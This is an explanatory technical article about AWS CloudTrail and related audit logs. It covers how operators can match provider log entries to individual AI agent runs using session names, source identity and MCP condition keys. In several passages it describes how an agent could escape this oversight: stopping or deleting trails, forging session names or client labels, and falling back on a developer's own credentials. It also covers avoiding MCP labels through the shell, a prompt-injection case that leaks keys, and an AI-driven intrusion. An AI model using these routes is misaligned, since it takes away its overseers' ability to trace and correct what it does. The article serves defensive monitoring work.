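A *provider audit log*, such as AWS's CloudTrail, is a service's own record of the requests it received. Because AWS writes the entries on its own side, an agent leaves the same kind of entry whether it uses a Python script, a Go program or a typed command. AWS says CloudTrail covers calls from any client, but only to "most" of its services.

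### The entry for a server launch

AWS's *Amazon EC2 example two* shows the full log entry for a `RunInstances` request, the operation that `aws ec2 run-instances` calls. The sample is from 2014, and AWS has since added fields to the format, but the ten below are still in use.

| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `userIdentity` | User "Alice", her account number and the public ID of her key | Principal whose credential signed the request |
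| `eventSource` | ec2.amazonaws.com | Service that received it |
| `eventName` | RunInstances | Operation |
| `eventTime` | 2014-11-05T21:35:27Z | When AWS completed the request |
| `sourceIPAddress` | 192.0.2.0 | Network address of the sender |
| `userAgent` | AWS Internal | Client software |
| `requestParameters` | One m3.medium server from image ami-b66ed3de, with two disks | What the sender asked for |
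| `responseElements` | Server i-81e2f56c, state "pending" | What AWS replied |
| `requestID` | 41c4b4f7-… | Number the service gave the request |
| `eventID` | cd75a605-… | Number CloudTrail gave the entry |

For an operator, `responseElements` is probably the most useful field. It contains the ID of a launched instance even if the harness cut the reply short, the agent's script printed only "done", or a timeout killed the CLI before the reply arrived.

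For a role, `userIdentity` gives the role's name, the session's name and the time the session began. Alice and an agent using her key look the same in this field unless the agent has a label or an identity of its own. The field can also name Alice for requests that neither she nor the agent sent. For example, one of her server's disks was encrypted, so EC2 requested a key from AWS's key-management service. That produced three more entries, two of which list Alice as the principal although EC2 sent the requests on her behalf.

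According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, the `sourceIPAddress` field contains a service's name instead of an address when another AWS service sends the request. The DN42 agent launched its servers through CloudFormation, so the log should show the agent's address on the request to deploy the template and CloudFormation's name on the launches that followed. An alert for large launches from the agent's address would have missed them.

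The `userAgent` field can give more detail than it does in Alice's entry. In AWS's *CloudTrail log file examples*, an entry from 2023 gives the versions of the CLI, Python and Linux, and the exact command, `ec2.start-instances`. But the client supplies this text and can send any text, so the field is a useful lead but weak evidence of which program made the request.

If the request or the reply is longer than 100 kilobytes, CloudTrail leaves that whole field out of the entry instead of shortening it. Judging by the length of Alice's reply, the reply to a single request for roughly 140 servers would reach the limit, and the entry would then contain none of their IDs. Customers who expect such requests can set up an *event data store*, a searchable database of CloudTrail entries, and configure it to accept entries of up to 1 megabyte.

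CloudTrail leaves the reply field empty for requests that only read data, so when an agent lists the account's servers, the log records the request but not the list. CloudTrail also removes some secrets. When a user creates a login key for a server, the entry keeps the key's fingerprint but replaces the key itself with a placeholder. This makes the log safer to share than a local trace such as the record of the PocketOS command, which would contain a working token.

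The log also records failed requests, with an error code and a message. If an agent tries to delete a database but lacks permission, the database is unchanged, and anyone reading the log can see the attempt and ask why it happened before the agent gets a credential with more permissions.

### Management events and data events

By default, CloudTrail logs only *management events*, which are control-plane operations such as changing a user's permissions. Logging for the other classes must be turned on. *Data events* are data-plane operations, such as deleting a file from a storage bucket or changing a record in DynamoDB, one of AWS's managed databases. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* lists two more classes, for requests that pass through private network endpoints and for unusual bursts of activity.

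By default, AWS CloudTrail logs every EC2 request as a management event, including requests that only list or describe servers. It logs much less of the activity in storage and databases. An agent that creates an empty bucket leaves an entry, but one that overwrites every file in an existing bucket may not, because file writes are data events. Customers have to turn on logging for data events, presumably because these are often very numerous. They have to do this in advance, since CloudTrail can't go back and log the requests it skipped.

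A guide to reading CloudTrail by AWS's incident-response team demonstrates the danger, apparently by accident. In its first example, an intruder lists the contents of a bucket at 14:31:25 and deletes the first of three files at 14:45:12. The responders write that the intruder "went silent" in between. They infer, partly from the lack of CloudTrail entries, that the intruder spent those 14 minutes choosing files and preparing a script. But the guide also prints lines from the storage service's separate access log, which show the same session copying two of the files at 14:34. The example uses placeholder names and addresses, so the discrepancy may be an editing slip. An investigator could easily make the same mistake with real logs, and it would be serious, because a company whose files an intruder has copied may have to notify its customers.

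The class for unusual bursts, called Insights, compares the current rate of requests with the normal rate. In AWS's sample, calls to one operation averaged 669 against a baseline of about 84. This comparison could help detect an agent stuck in a loop, but it seems a poor guard against a bill like DN42's, because a few requests for very large servers can cost more than thousands of requests that list servers.

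### Retention, delay and order

AWS turns on CloudTrail when a customer opens an account. Its *Event history* keeps the last 90 days of management events, which customers can search for free. To keep events longer, or to log data events at all, a customer has to create an event data store or a *trail*, which delivers log files to a storage bucket. AWS delivers one copy of the management events to a bucket for free but charges for the storage.

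Ninety days of event history is enough to investigate a surprising bill, but it may be too short to trace a user account or access key that an agent created unnoticed, because the entry recording its creation could be gone by the time somebody misuses it. Event history is also separate for each AWS region, so if an agent launches a server in a region its operator never uses, the operator has to think of looking there. A trail can cover every region, and trails created through the AWS website do so automatically, but the CLI can also create trails that cover only one.

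Log entries take a few minutes to arrive. AWS's *Getting and viewing your CloudTrail log files* gives an average of about five minutes after the request, but doesn't guarantee it. AWS quoted 15 minutes until March 2023, according to Tracebit, a security company that monitors CloudTrail for its customers. Tracebit's software processes entries within seconds, so nearly all of its delay in detecting an event comes from waiting for AWS to deliver the log file.

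Five minutes is still far quicker than billing data, but it is an average, and some entries take longer. A log file can contain entries from any earlier time, and CloudTrail notes the reason for late ones, such as heavy traffic or an outage. An operator who checks the log ten minutes after a run and finds nothing therefore can't be sure that the agent did nothing. Querying EC2 directly is a safer way to find leftover servers at the end of a run, while CloudTrail is better for finding out later who launched them.

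The entries also come in no particular order. In Alice's sample, the launch at 21:35:27 is followed by entries from 21:35:35, 21:35:32 and 21:35:47. Sorting by time only partly fixes this, because the sample times are in whole seconds and each comes from the clock of whichever AWS machine handled the request. An agent's script can easily send several requests within a second, and the timestamps then don't establish which came first.

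Resource IDs help here, because nobody can delete a particular server until AWS has given it an ID. Securosis' *Getting Started with CloudTrail Security Queries* advises investigators to search both requests and replies for a server's ID. AWS assigns the ID only after receiving the launch request, so the ID first appears in the reply. Later commands, such as the one to terminate the server, contain it in the request. A search of requests alone would find those later commands but miss the launch.

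### How signed digests reveal tampering

Once a trail has put its log files in a bucket, anyone with enough access to that bucket can edit or delete them. CloudTrail can't prevent this, but it can make the change detectable. It uses a hash function called SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a short string. If someone alters even one character of the file, the string comes out different. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes the procedure:

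1. CloudTrail computes the hash of each log file it delivers.
2. Every hour, it writes a *digest file* that lists the hour's log files with their hashes.
3. It includes the signature of the previous digest, so that the digests form a chain.
4. It signs the new digest with a private key that only AWS holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

The sample digest in AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* covers one hour and lists one log file with its hash. If an intruder removed the entry for a server launch from that log file, the file's hash would no longer match the one in the digest. If the intruder then changed the digest to match, the digest's signature would fail, and the intruder has no key to make a new one. Deleting the digest would also be detectable, because the next digest refers to it by name.

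Even an hour with no activity gets a digest, with an empty list, so an investigator can tell a quiet hour from one whose files someone has deleted. This is an advantage over local traces, where an empty recording could mean that nothing happened or that the tracer was attached to the wrong library.

AWS says it is "computationally infeasible" to change the log files without detection. That is fair for the files the digests cover, provided that someone runs the check. Once validation is on, CloudTrail writes the digests, but the customer has to run `validate-logs`, which starts from the most recent digest in the chosen period. The command reports which files have been changed or deleted but can't restore them. Event history may still have a copy of recent management events, but not of data events.

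According to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*, the website turns validation on by default for new trails, while the CLI needs an extra option. If a developer asks an agent to set up logging, the agent will probably use the CLI and could easily create a trail that works but has no digests.

The chain can also break for innocent reasons. If the bucket's permissions are wrong, CloudTrail holds the digests back and delivers them later, possibly out of order. If a customer turns validation off on 2 January and on again on 10 January, CloudTrail never writes digests for the days between, and the first digest after the gap leaves the fields for the previous digest empty.

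### Can the agent switch the log off?

The permission system that protects other resources in the customer's account also protects trails, so an agent with administrator access can stop or delete a trail with a single command. It might do so without wanting to hide anything. For example, an agent told to cut the cloud bill might reasonably decide that years of stored log files were a waste of money.

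This wouldn't erase everything. Stopping a trail is itself a management event, and CloudTrail delivers one last digest that can cover entries up to and including the request to stop. Failed attempts also leave entries. One of AWS's samples records a user trying to change the settings of a trail that CloudTrail couldn't find. Event history also continues, and AWS describes it as immutable. The operator would lose data events from then on and, if the agent also deleted the bucket's contents, everything older than 90 days, because only the trail was keeping them.

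A digest gives little protection against an agent like this, because it reveals the loss only after the fact. Keeping the log out of the agent's reach is better. CloudTrail can deliver log files from several accounts to one bucket, so a company can put that bucket in an account for which no agent has a credential. The company can also add an explicit "deny" on changes to the trail. Both steps take little work, but somebody has to do them before handing over the credential, and a hobbyist with one AWS account is unlikely to.

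### Inside the machine

CloudTrail logs requests to AWS, so it misses much of what happens inside a server. When someone connects to a server through AWS's EC2 Instance Connect service, CloudTrail can log the user, the server, the name of the account on the server and the public key used to log in. It doesn't log anything the user types afterwards. If a program on the server sends a request to AWS, CloudTrail can log that too, which fills one of the gaps in the local trace. But if the program runs calculations or contacts a website outside AWS, CloudTrail has no request to log. If the DN42 agent had started its scan, the log would have described the scanning servers in detail but left out the scan itself.

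The log also has no entry for a server finishing its start-up. The closest entry in Alice's sample comes 20 seconds after the launch, when EC2 decrypts her second disk's key to mount the disk. That shows the launch got further than "pending". Without encryption, the log would lack the three extra entries and have none after the reply.

Templates hide details in a similar way. In the second example in AWS's incident-response guide, someone uses CloudFormation to set up servers that mine cryptocurrency at the customer's expense. The log entry for the deployment gives the name of the group of resources, "CRYPTO", and the network it belongs in. The responders had to read the template to find out what the intruder had built. In this case the name revealed the purpose, but an agent is more likely to choose a name like "dn42-index", which would look harmless even if the deployment ran up a bill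 for dozens of large servers.

### The reason for a request

CloudTrail doesn't record why someone sent a request, and its other fields only weakly indicate the reason. In the guide's file-deletion example, the intruder's session was named "dev-migration-script", which sounds like routine work. The responders checked the name and the network address against the company's records of planned deployments and found that no such migration existed. A company that lets agents run whatever commands they judge necessary may have no comparable record of what should have happened, apart from the prompts it gave them.

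The same responders also took the timing as a sign of a script, because the three deletions came six or seven seconds apart. They may be right about this case, but similar intervals could also come from an AI agent that reads each result before sending the next command, or from a person pasting commands from a list.

A missing reason matters less if the log entry shows how important the affected resource was, which the volume ID in the PocketOS command did not. AWS customers can attach a tag such as "production" to a resource, and AWS's *Enrich CloudTrail events by adding resource tag keys* explains how to include the tags in log entries. This works only in an event data store, not in Event history or an ordinary trail, and entries for deletions may lack the tags. An operator who wants to know afterwards whether an agent deleted something important would do better to keep a separate inventory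 of resources.

### Google Cloud, Azure and Railway

The other two large cloud providers, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, make a similar distinction between managing a resource and using what it holds. Google Cloud always logs administrative changes but leaves most data access logging off until the customer enables it. Azure keeps its activity log for 90 days, like CloudTrail's Event history, and customers have to set up separate logs for what happens inside a database or storage account.

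Providers differ in how they log requests that only read information. By default, AWS logs a request to list the servers in an account. Azure's activity log leaves out read requests, and Google counts most of them as data access. An agent that looked around an account for an hour without changing anything would therefore leave a long record in AWS and perhaps none in the other two. Without that record, it would be much harder to understand how an agent came to pick the wrong target.

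Railway, the smaller provider that hosted PocketOS's database, records less in its log than CloudTrail does. The fields Railway lists for each entry do not include the sender's network address or the full request and reply. Every entry does include the environment, without anyone having to set up tags, so the log is more helpful than CloudTrail in this respect.

### An AI-run intrusion, seen from the provider's side

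An investigator sometimes has only the provider's log, because the agent belongs to an intruder. Elastic Security Labs' *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* (2026) presents the CloudTrail record of such a case, an intrusion involving the AI attack tool CyberStrikeAI. The intrusion lasted 16 days and involved eight AWS identities in four accounts. Elastic also wrote two detection rules based on the intrusion.

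The case involved eight identities, which makes it good evidence for the value of provider logs. A tracer on any one machine would have had no basis for connecting them, whereas CloudTrail uses the same format for all of them. Several fields can help link them. Two identities may share a network address or an unusual client name. When one identity obtains temporary credentials for a role, the entry for that request includes the role's name. When a single action involves two accounts, CloudTrail can send an entry to each, with the same ID in both.

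Sixteen days also falls within the 90 days of events that AWS keeps by default. But each account has its own Event history, so without a central trail, an investigator would have to suspect that all four accounts were involved and then search each one region by region.

The burst in the title is harder to interpret. Fifty-six calls in 141 milliseconds is one every two and a half milliseconds. No person could send requests that fast by hand, and a language model couldn't have chosen them one at a time, because it needs much longer than that to write a single command. One earlier decision probably started a program that sent the whole batch. That decision could appear as a single line in a tool-call log on the intruder's machine, but CloudTrail has only the 56 entries for the calls that followed.

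The speed is therefore strong evidence of automation but not of AI, since an ordinary script can do the same. One of Elastic's standard rules triggers an alert when a single identity uses the AWS CLI to make more than five different kinds of information-gathering request within ten seconds. Elastic rates this alert as low severity, and *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource* lists harmless causes, including inventory scripts, security scanners and Terraform. A company's own coding agent could presumably trigger the rule several times in an afternoon while investigating why a service is slow.

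The 141-millisecond figure also must come from a finer timestamp than those in AWS's sample entries, which record only whole seconds. An operator who wants to search for similar bursts should first check whether their own copy of the log is precise enough. If it isn't, they can count requests per second instead, since 56 requests in 141 milliseconds would fall within at most two consecutive seconds.

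To attribute an intrusion to an AI tool, an investigator needs evidence besides speed, such as a client name or network address known to be linked to the tool. CloudTrail contains only the requests that reached AWS. It doesn't include the instructions the intruder gave the agent, the options the agent considered and dropped, or what it did with the information it received. Those would be in the tool-call log on the intruder's computer, which a victim is unlikely to see. An operator investigating their own agent can have both records if they kept the local one.

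## How can an entry in the provider's log be matched to one agent run?

Suppose a developer, Alice, asks a coding agent to clean up some test servers while she works in the same AWS account. The agent uses the credentials saved on her laptop. CloudTrail records several hundred entries under her name that day, including the deletion of a disk that somebody still needed. That entry would look the same whether Alice, the agent, or a second agent running in another window had deleted the disk.

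Alice can compare the time of the deletion with the agent's tool-call log. This may be enough to match one conspicuous request, but it works badly for a script that sent fifty requests in a few seconds. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse case, in which a hidden instruction makes an agent leak its developer's AWS credentials and delete a project's history. Because the agent has all the developer's privileges, the logs contain only "a sequence of seemingly legitimate tool invocations".

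To tell the runs apart, Alice needs a label that AWS copies into its log entries. AWS offers several, which differ in who chooses them and which entries they appear in.

### A session for each run

A program gets temporary credentials for an AWS role by calling `AssumeRole` with a session name. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, that name appears in the identity field of log entries for requests made with those credentials. If the program that starts the agent (the launcher) requests a new session for every run and includes the run's number in the session name, a search for `AgentTest/run-0412` finds the entries for run 412 under the role AgentTest.

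The session name has to be different for each run. AWS's sample code for agents names every session `agent-data-reader`, so a developer who copies it unchanged will get log entries that distinguish agents from people but not one run from another. Each session also has its own temporary key ID and start time, so an operator who saved the key ID could still tell the runs apart. But AWS warns that the key ID may be missing from an entry or empty, so it can only serve as a backup.

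Whoever calls `AssumeRole` picks the session name. An agent that makes the call itself can pick any name the role accepts, including another run's name. If the launcher makes the call and gives the agent only the resulting credentials, the agent can't rename the session.

That protection is weak on a laptop where the agent can still read Alice's own credentials. It can add `--profile alice` to a command, and the request goes out under her name with no run number. It may do this innocently, because a command with the restricted role failed and a saved profile was available.

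AWS notes that a developer can choose which role a ready-made coding assistant such as Claude Code uses, but can't make it attach labels to its calls. A short wrapper script can instead request a labelled session, then start the assistant with that session's temporary credentials in its environment.

### Session tags and source identity

The launcher can attach two more labels when it requests the session:

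`aws sts assume-role --role-arn arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/AgentTest --role-session-name run-0412 --source-identity alice.run-0412 --tags Key=AccessType,Value=AI`

*Session tags* are pairs of a name and a value, such as `AccessType` and `AI`. Policies can check them, so an administrator can forbid deletions in any session with that tag. They are less convenient for reading logs. In AWS's example, the tags appear in the entry for the `AssumeRole` call, and an investigator has to use the session name to find the session's other actions.

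The *source identity* is a text value that appears both in the `AssumeRole` entry and in the entries for what the session does afterwards. Its main advantage is that it carries over when an agent uses one role to obtain another, which AWS calls role chaining. Suppose run 412 assumes a second role, Deploy, and names the new session "deploy". The session name no longer contains the run number, and the tags are lost too unless the launcher marked them as transitive. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, nobody can change the source identity once it is set, and AWS rejects an attempt to switch roles with a different one. If the new role doesn't permit a source identity, AWS returns an "Access Denied" error rather than starting a session without one.

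Before AWS added the SourceIdentity attribute, investigators had to note the new temporary key each time a user assumed another role, as Griggs describes in *Keep track of AWS user activity with SourceIdentity attribute*. This method still works for sessions that nobody labelled, but if one log entry is missing, investigators can't link the later keys to the original user.

AWS designed the source identity mainly to identify people, and its own cost-analysis agent, the FinOps Agent (in preview), uses it that way. AWS's *Monitoring and observability* explains that many users of the agent share a role, and that each session's source identity contains the user's ID. The agent's requests to other services carry the same ID. An administrator can therefore find everything the agent did for one user, but can't use the ID to tell apart three conversations that user had with it in an afternoon.

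A value such as `alice.run-0412` meets both needs. AWS allows 2 to 64 characters, including full stops and hyphens, and a policy can require the value to begin with the caller's own user name. AWS doesn't check that the rest is accurate. If a source identity is compulsory, people can't switch to the role through the AWS website. AWS lists this as a limitation, but it is helpful for a role meant only for agents, because Alice is less likely to end up working in it herself.

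### Labels from the client software

Some tools label their requests by default, in the user-agent text sent with each one. Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant, adds one marker to requests from its command-line version and another to those from its code-editor version, according to an AWS article summarised by AWS News (2025). Policies can check for these markers, for instance to let the assistant read but not write.

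The marker is easy to lose by accident. A user named ymhiroki reported that the editor version adds it only if the command contains the text `aws`. When the assistant ran `bash ./test.sh`, a script that called AWS, the log entry had no marker. A policy that blocks writes only when the marker is present would have allowed any writes the script made.

The AWS CLI adds a more useful label, a 12-character session ID computed from a machine ID, the terminal's name and the time. Classmethod's *Trying Out Disabling the Session ID with the AWS CLI Environment Variable* (2026) describes a test in which the ID from a command that created a firewall group also appeared in CloudTrail. The CLI picks a new ID after 30 minutes without a command, so two short runs in the same terminal could share an ID, and a run that paused for an hour between commands would have two. A setting introduced in July 2026 removes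 the ID.

These labels are worth checking after something goes wrong if nobody set up sessions in advance. They are little help in identifying an agent that conceals its activity, because the client controls the text.

### The keys that AWS's MCP servers add

An agent can also reach AWS through an MCP server that AWS runs. The AWS MCP Server, which became generally available in May 2026 (InfoQ, 2026), has a tool that can do almost anything the AWS CLI can. AWS runs similar servers for its container services.

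According to AWS, the agent's client signs a request with the developer's credentials and sends it to the MCP server. The server checks the signature, adds two labels and forwards the request to the service that will carry it out, which then checks the developer's permissions. The label `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` has the value "true", and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` gives the name of the server, such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`.

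Both labels are *condition keys*, facts about a request that a policy can test. A company can let its developers delete files by hand but deny the same deletion when `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true. Kunal Parsewar, an engineer quoted by InfoQ, complained that the server has no gateway for restricting particular operations. Policies that use these keys largely resolve that complaint for requests that go through the server.

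In AWS's sample log entry for a forwarded request, `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` appears instead of the key names, in the fields for the invoking service, the sender's address and the client software. The principal is still the developer's role, so if the launcher started a session for the run, the entry contains both labels.

AWS adds the keys inside its own service and says callers can't forge them, which seems right. But an agent with a shell can avoid them. AWS says that if the agent runs `aws s3 rm`, or a Python script that uses boto3, the request goes directly to AWS and the key isn't set. A policy that blocks deletions through the MCP server doesn't affect those requests. AWS suggests removing shell access from agents that need only the MCP server, which is sensible for a billing assistant but impractical for a coding agent.

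AWS's documents are inconsistent about whether direct requests include the key. The security article says they don't. The reference page says the key "returns `false`" for them, but also that it is included only when an MCP server makes the request. A policy that denies deletions when the key is true works in either case. A policy that allows deletions only when the key is false might block everyone's deletions if the key is absent, so an administrator should test it first.

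#### Forwarded requests are data events

AWS also says that CloudTrail classifies the requests these servers forward as data events, which customers have to switch on. If an agent launches a server from the shell, CloudTrail logs the launch by default as a management event. It logs the same launch through the AWS MCP Server, with a clearer label, only if the customer has switched on data events.

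The sample in AWS's article doesn't settle how far this goes, because it shows an agent reading a file from a storage bucket, which is a data event anyway. AWS's logging page for the server is also unclear. It says customers without a trail can see the server's events in Event history, which holds only management events, but its sample entry has the category "Data". An operator can find out by sending one harmless request through the server and looking for it in the log.

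With data events on, the server also writes its own entry for each tool call. AWS's sample entry contains an exact copy of the agent's request, the reply, a request ID and the MCP session ID. The session ID comes closer to identifying a run than the two keys do, because the keys have the same values for every agent that uses the server. However, an agent that reconnects halfway through a task would presumably get a new session ID. A tool that the agent's client lists as `aws___retrieve_skill` appears in CloudTrail as `retrieve_skill`, so any comparison with a local trace has to allow for this small difference in names.

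Companies that run their own MCP servers don't get the keys. They have to change the server's code to request a session with tags, and the tags are only as trustworthy as that code.

| Label | Who sets it | Can the agent forge or avoid it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Session name | Whoever requests the session | It can choose the name if it requests the session |
| Session tags | Whoever requests the session | As above, and by default a second role drops them |
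| Source identity | Whoever requests the first session in a chain | It can't change an existing value |
| Text from the client | The client software | It can forge, change or remove the text |
| AWS's MCP keys | AWS | It can't forge them but can avoid them by using the shell |

An agent can avoid any of the first three labels as well if it finds another credential to use.

### When one service triggers another

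In *AWS marked the agent traffic*, Pico describes a problem that customers of the AWS MCP Server could run into. A company's policy might deny deletions through the server but let its agent use the server to run a Lambda function. If that function then deletes a file, it uses its own role, so the deletion request doesn't have the MCP condition keys and the policy doesn't apply.

AWS's documentation supports this, though the result depends on how the first service calls the second. AWS services commonly call each other in two ways.

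Some services pass on the caller's identity when they call another service on the caller's behalf. AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025) explains that the forwarded request carries the caller's identity, permissions and session attributes, and that the receiving service checks the caller's permissions again. If an agent asks CloudFormation to create an encrypted database table, CloudFormation calls the database service, which calls the key-management service, and all three requests have the agent's role as their principal. The `aws:CalledVia` label lists the services in between.

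In the second case, the service uses its own role. Lambda does this whenever a function calls AWS, and CloudFormation does it if the customer has given it a service role. AWS confirms that `aws:CalledVia` is then absent. The new log entry has a different principal and session name, and it doesn't include the agent's run number.

Pico is therefore right about Lambda, and probably also about the other services on his list that run customers' programs under separate roles. The documentation is less clear about whether the MCP keys remain when CloudFormation forwards a request that first came through the MCP server. AWS defines the keys for requests that the MCP server makes, and doesn't promise that they stay attached when another service forwards the request. The session name is the safer label for matching entries to a run. The source identity may be missing here, because AWS says CloudTrail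 doesn't capture it when a service acts on behalf of a user who signed in through a company's login system.

Pico, who sells a competing product that signs agents' actions, also writes that CloudTrail doesn't group an agent's calls into sessions. That is too strong, because the server's own entries include an MCP session ID. A simpler method than signing can partly solve the Lambda problem. The agent's harness can include the run number in the function's input, and the function can write it to its own log next to the ID of each request it sends.

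Even without that, an investigator may be able to trace a deleted file past the function that deleted it to whoever ran the function. According to AWS, the identity field can include the resource that received the credentials, such as a Lambda function. The investigator can then look for whoever ran that function at the time of the deletion. If ten callers ran it in the same minute, the entry won't show which of them caused the deletion.

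Servers are easier to trace. In an intrusion that AWS describes, the session name in the log is the ID of an EC2 server, because the credentials came from the role attached to that server. An investigator can therefore search for session names that match the IDs of the servers an agent launched. However, the intruder in this case had taken the credentials from the server and was using them from a Windows computer, so the session name identifies the server that received the credentials, but not necessarily the machine that sent the request.

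### Signed tokens that identify the user

Another approach starts with the person instead of the AWS session. *When AI Agents Call AWS, Who Does AWS Think They Are?* (Ellin, 2026) describes a version from Teleport, which sells access-control software. Teleport's version is for agents that call Lambda functions as tools through AgentCore, AWS's hosting service for agents.

When Alice logs in, Teleport signs a token containing her name and roles and gives it to her client. The token expires within an hour. The client sends it with each tool call, and AgentCore checks the signature and rejects the call if the token is forged or expired. A small program then copies Alice's name from the token into the tool's input and checks with a separate policy service whether she may use that tool. If she may, the function runs and receives her name as a parameter.

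An agent can't change the name without invalidating the signature, so the name is harder to forge than a session name the agent picks for itself. The function can also use the name to limit what it returns, for example to Alice's own orders.

Ellin says that CloudTrail then records the user's identity, but the published code doesn't show how. The code passes the user's name to the function, which calls AWS with its own role. CloudTrail would record that role, which is the problem his article sets out to solve. The function could instead request a new session with Alice's name as the source identity. AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* also describes a built-in method, in which an application includes proof of the user's identity when it requests a session, and CloudTrail then logs the user's ID with every action the role takes.

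Both methods identify the person behind a request, so they suit a company whose staff share one agent. They wouldn't help Alice tell her three agents apart, because all three would carry her name. For a developer with several agents, a separate session name for each run is simpler and more exact. The source identity can also include both the person and the run.

Some evidence of the person behind an agent exists even if nobody prepared to record it. TrailTool, a command-line program for reading CloudTrail, looks for the entry that AWS writes when a developer uses `aws login` to get credentials for an agent, then links the agent's session to the developer's. When an agent signs in to the AWS MCP Server through OAuth, a common login standard, AWS includes the ID of the sign-in session with later calls.

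### A matching procedure

With a label in place, an operator can use request IDs to compare the local trace with the provider's log request by request. AWS returns the ID with the reply and also writes it in the log entry. Matching by ID is much more exact than matching by timestamp.

1. **Request a session.** The launcher creates a run number, puts it in the session name and the source identity, and saves the temporary key's ID and expiry time with the local trace.
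2. **Start the agent with those credentials only.** The sandbox should not be able to read the developer's saved ones.
3. **Save the request IDs.** A wrapper around the agent's AWS tools writes down the ID from each reply, with the time and the operation.
4. **Wait.** Programs that the agent left running can keep using the session until it expires, so the operator should wait for that and then perhaps another hour for late entries.
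5. **Collect the entries.** The operator searches for the session name in every region, and in every account where the role has access.
6. **Join the two lists.** A request ID in both lists is *matched*. A local record without an entry is *local only*, and an entry without a local record is *provider only*.
7. **Follow what the run created.** The operator takes the IDs of new servers, functions and roles from the replies and searches for requests that those sent.

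Saving the request IDs takes the most work. In Python, boto3 includes the ID in each reply, but a script has to save it. The CLI doesn't normally print the ID. Its `--debug` option does, but can also print the session's token, so that output needs the same protection as a credential. A probe that reads decrypted traffic would also capture the ID if it covers the CLI's encryption library.

The session name is necessary even though request IDs are unique. Without it, an operator could check whether each local record has an entry in the log, but couldn't tell which of the thousands of remaining entries belonged to the run, and the run's unexpected actions are most likely to be among those entries.

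### An invented run of ten calls

The following run is invented. Alice's agent has to compare two versions of a program on fresh servers. The launcher starts a one-hour session called `run-0412` at 10:00. The account's trail records management events in all regions, and data events are off. The local trace contains ten calls:

| Call | Time | Local record | Request ID | Same ID in CloudTrail? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
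| 1 | 10:02:10 | List servers | a1 | Yes |
| 2 | 10:03:05 | Deploy the template "bench" | a2 | Yes |
| 3 | 10:05:40 | Check the deployment | a3 | Yes |
| 4 | 10:06:15 | Upload a file to an existing bucket | a4 | No |
| 5 | 10:07:00 | Launch a server (killed at the time limit) | None | – |
| 6 | 10:07:45 | Launch a server | a6 | Yes |
| 7 | 10:09:20 | Tag that server through the AWS MCP Server | a7 | No |
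| 8 | 10:20:00 | Run `tidy.py`, which prints "done" | None | – |
| 9 | 10:21:30 | Terminate the server from call 6 | a9 | Yes |
| 10 | 10:22:10 | List servers | a10 | Yes |

At noon, Alice searches CloudTrail for the session name and finds twelve entries. Six match calls in the local trace, which leaves four calls that are local only. The other six entries are provider only:

| Entry | Time | Operation | Sender |
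| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p1 | 10:03:09 | Create a firewall group | CloudFormation |
| p2 | 10:03:21 | Launch server i-0b1 | CloudFormation |
| p3 | 10:03:22 | Launch server i-0b2 | CloudFormation |
| p4 | 10:07:02 | Launch server i-0c5 | Alice's laptop |
| p5 | 10:20:03 | Delete disk vol-031 | Alice's laptop |
| p6 | 10:20:03 | Delete disk vol-032 | Alice's laptop |

(A real deployment would leave more entries than this, because CloudFormation also checks on the resources it creates.)

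Entries p1 to p3 come from the template. They have the run's session name because CloudFormation forwarded the agent's identity. The agent made only one deployment. If it had deployed the template several times, as the DN42 agent did, Alice would need CloudFormation's list of the resources in each copy to match each entry to a deployment.

Entry p4 belongs to call 5, because the operation is the same and the times are two seconds apart. The local trace has no request ID for this call because the harness killed the CLI before the reply came back. The agent assumed the launch had failed, launched another server in call 6 and later terminated only that one. Server i-0c5, launched in call 5, is still running, which makes this the most expensive finding. It would have been in the list that the agent requested in call 10, but the agent didn't know it had launched the server and could easily have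 assumed it was somebody else's.

Entries p5 and p6 are timestamped three seconds after `tidy.py` started. The script deleted two disks and printed "done". Alice should read the script to confirm this, then find out what was on the disks.

Calls 4 and 7 have no entries because the account isn't set to log data events. Uploading a file is a data event, and according to AWS, so is any request that its MCP server forwards. Alice can look for the file in the bucket and the tag on the server, although the server from call 6 may no longer be visible by then.

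Alice has now explained every leftover, but the run can still cause new entries. The template attached a role to server `i-0b1`, and a scheduled job in the program on that server launches another server at two the next morning. The entry for that launch has the server's role as its principal and `i-0b1` as its session name, so a search for `run-0412` will never find it. Alice would find it only by searching again the following day for the IDs of the servers the run created, and she has to keep searching for as long as those servers exist.

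### What other leftovers can mean

A local-only record doesn't prove that nothing happened. Alice should first search for the request ID without the session name. If the entry turns up under another principal, the agent used a different credential, which is a much more serious discovery than a missing entry. If it doesn't turn up anywhere, there are several ordinary possibilities:

- The entry is late, or it is in another region or account.
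- The operation is a data event, or belongs to a service that CloudTrail doesn't cover.
- The request never reached AWS, for instance because the sandbox blocked it. A record without a request ID points this way, but as call 5 shows, it could also mean that the reply was lost.
- The agent tried to assume a role in another company account, and AWS refused. AWS doesn't log such refusals in the target account, so the operator has to look in the account the agent was using.
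- The local record is wrong. The harness may have logged a command that never ran.

Entries that appear only in the provider's log usually come from scripts that print little or from services acting for the agent. They also come from automatic retries, which the AWS CLI and boto3 make when AWS rejects a request because too many are arriving. Each attempt has its own request ID, but a script normally receives only the last one. The failed attempts are easy to recognise because they have an error code and a successful request follows soon afterwards.

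Other entries that appear only in the provider's log deserve more attention. If an entry has the right session name but an unfamiliar network address, somebody may have stolen the temporary credentials. If it comes from the agent's machine after the agent has exited, a process is probably still running there. An entry could also belong to a helper agent that inherited the credentials but writes its own tool-call log. In that case, the local trace was incomplete, and the launcher should give each helper a separate session.

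### Why a clean match does not prove completeness

The local trace and CloudTrail can match even when both are missing the same event. Suppose `tidy.py` had overwritten a file in a storage bucket instead of deleting disks. The local trace would have no request ID for the overwrite, and CloudTrail would have no entry for it because data events were off. Alice would see "done" and no unmatched entries in the log, although the file's original contents were gone.

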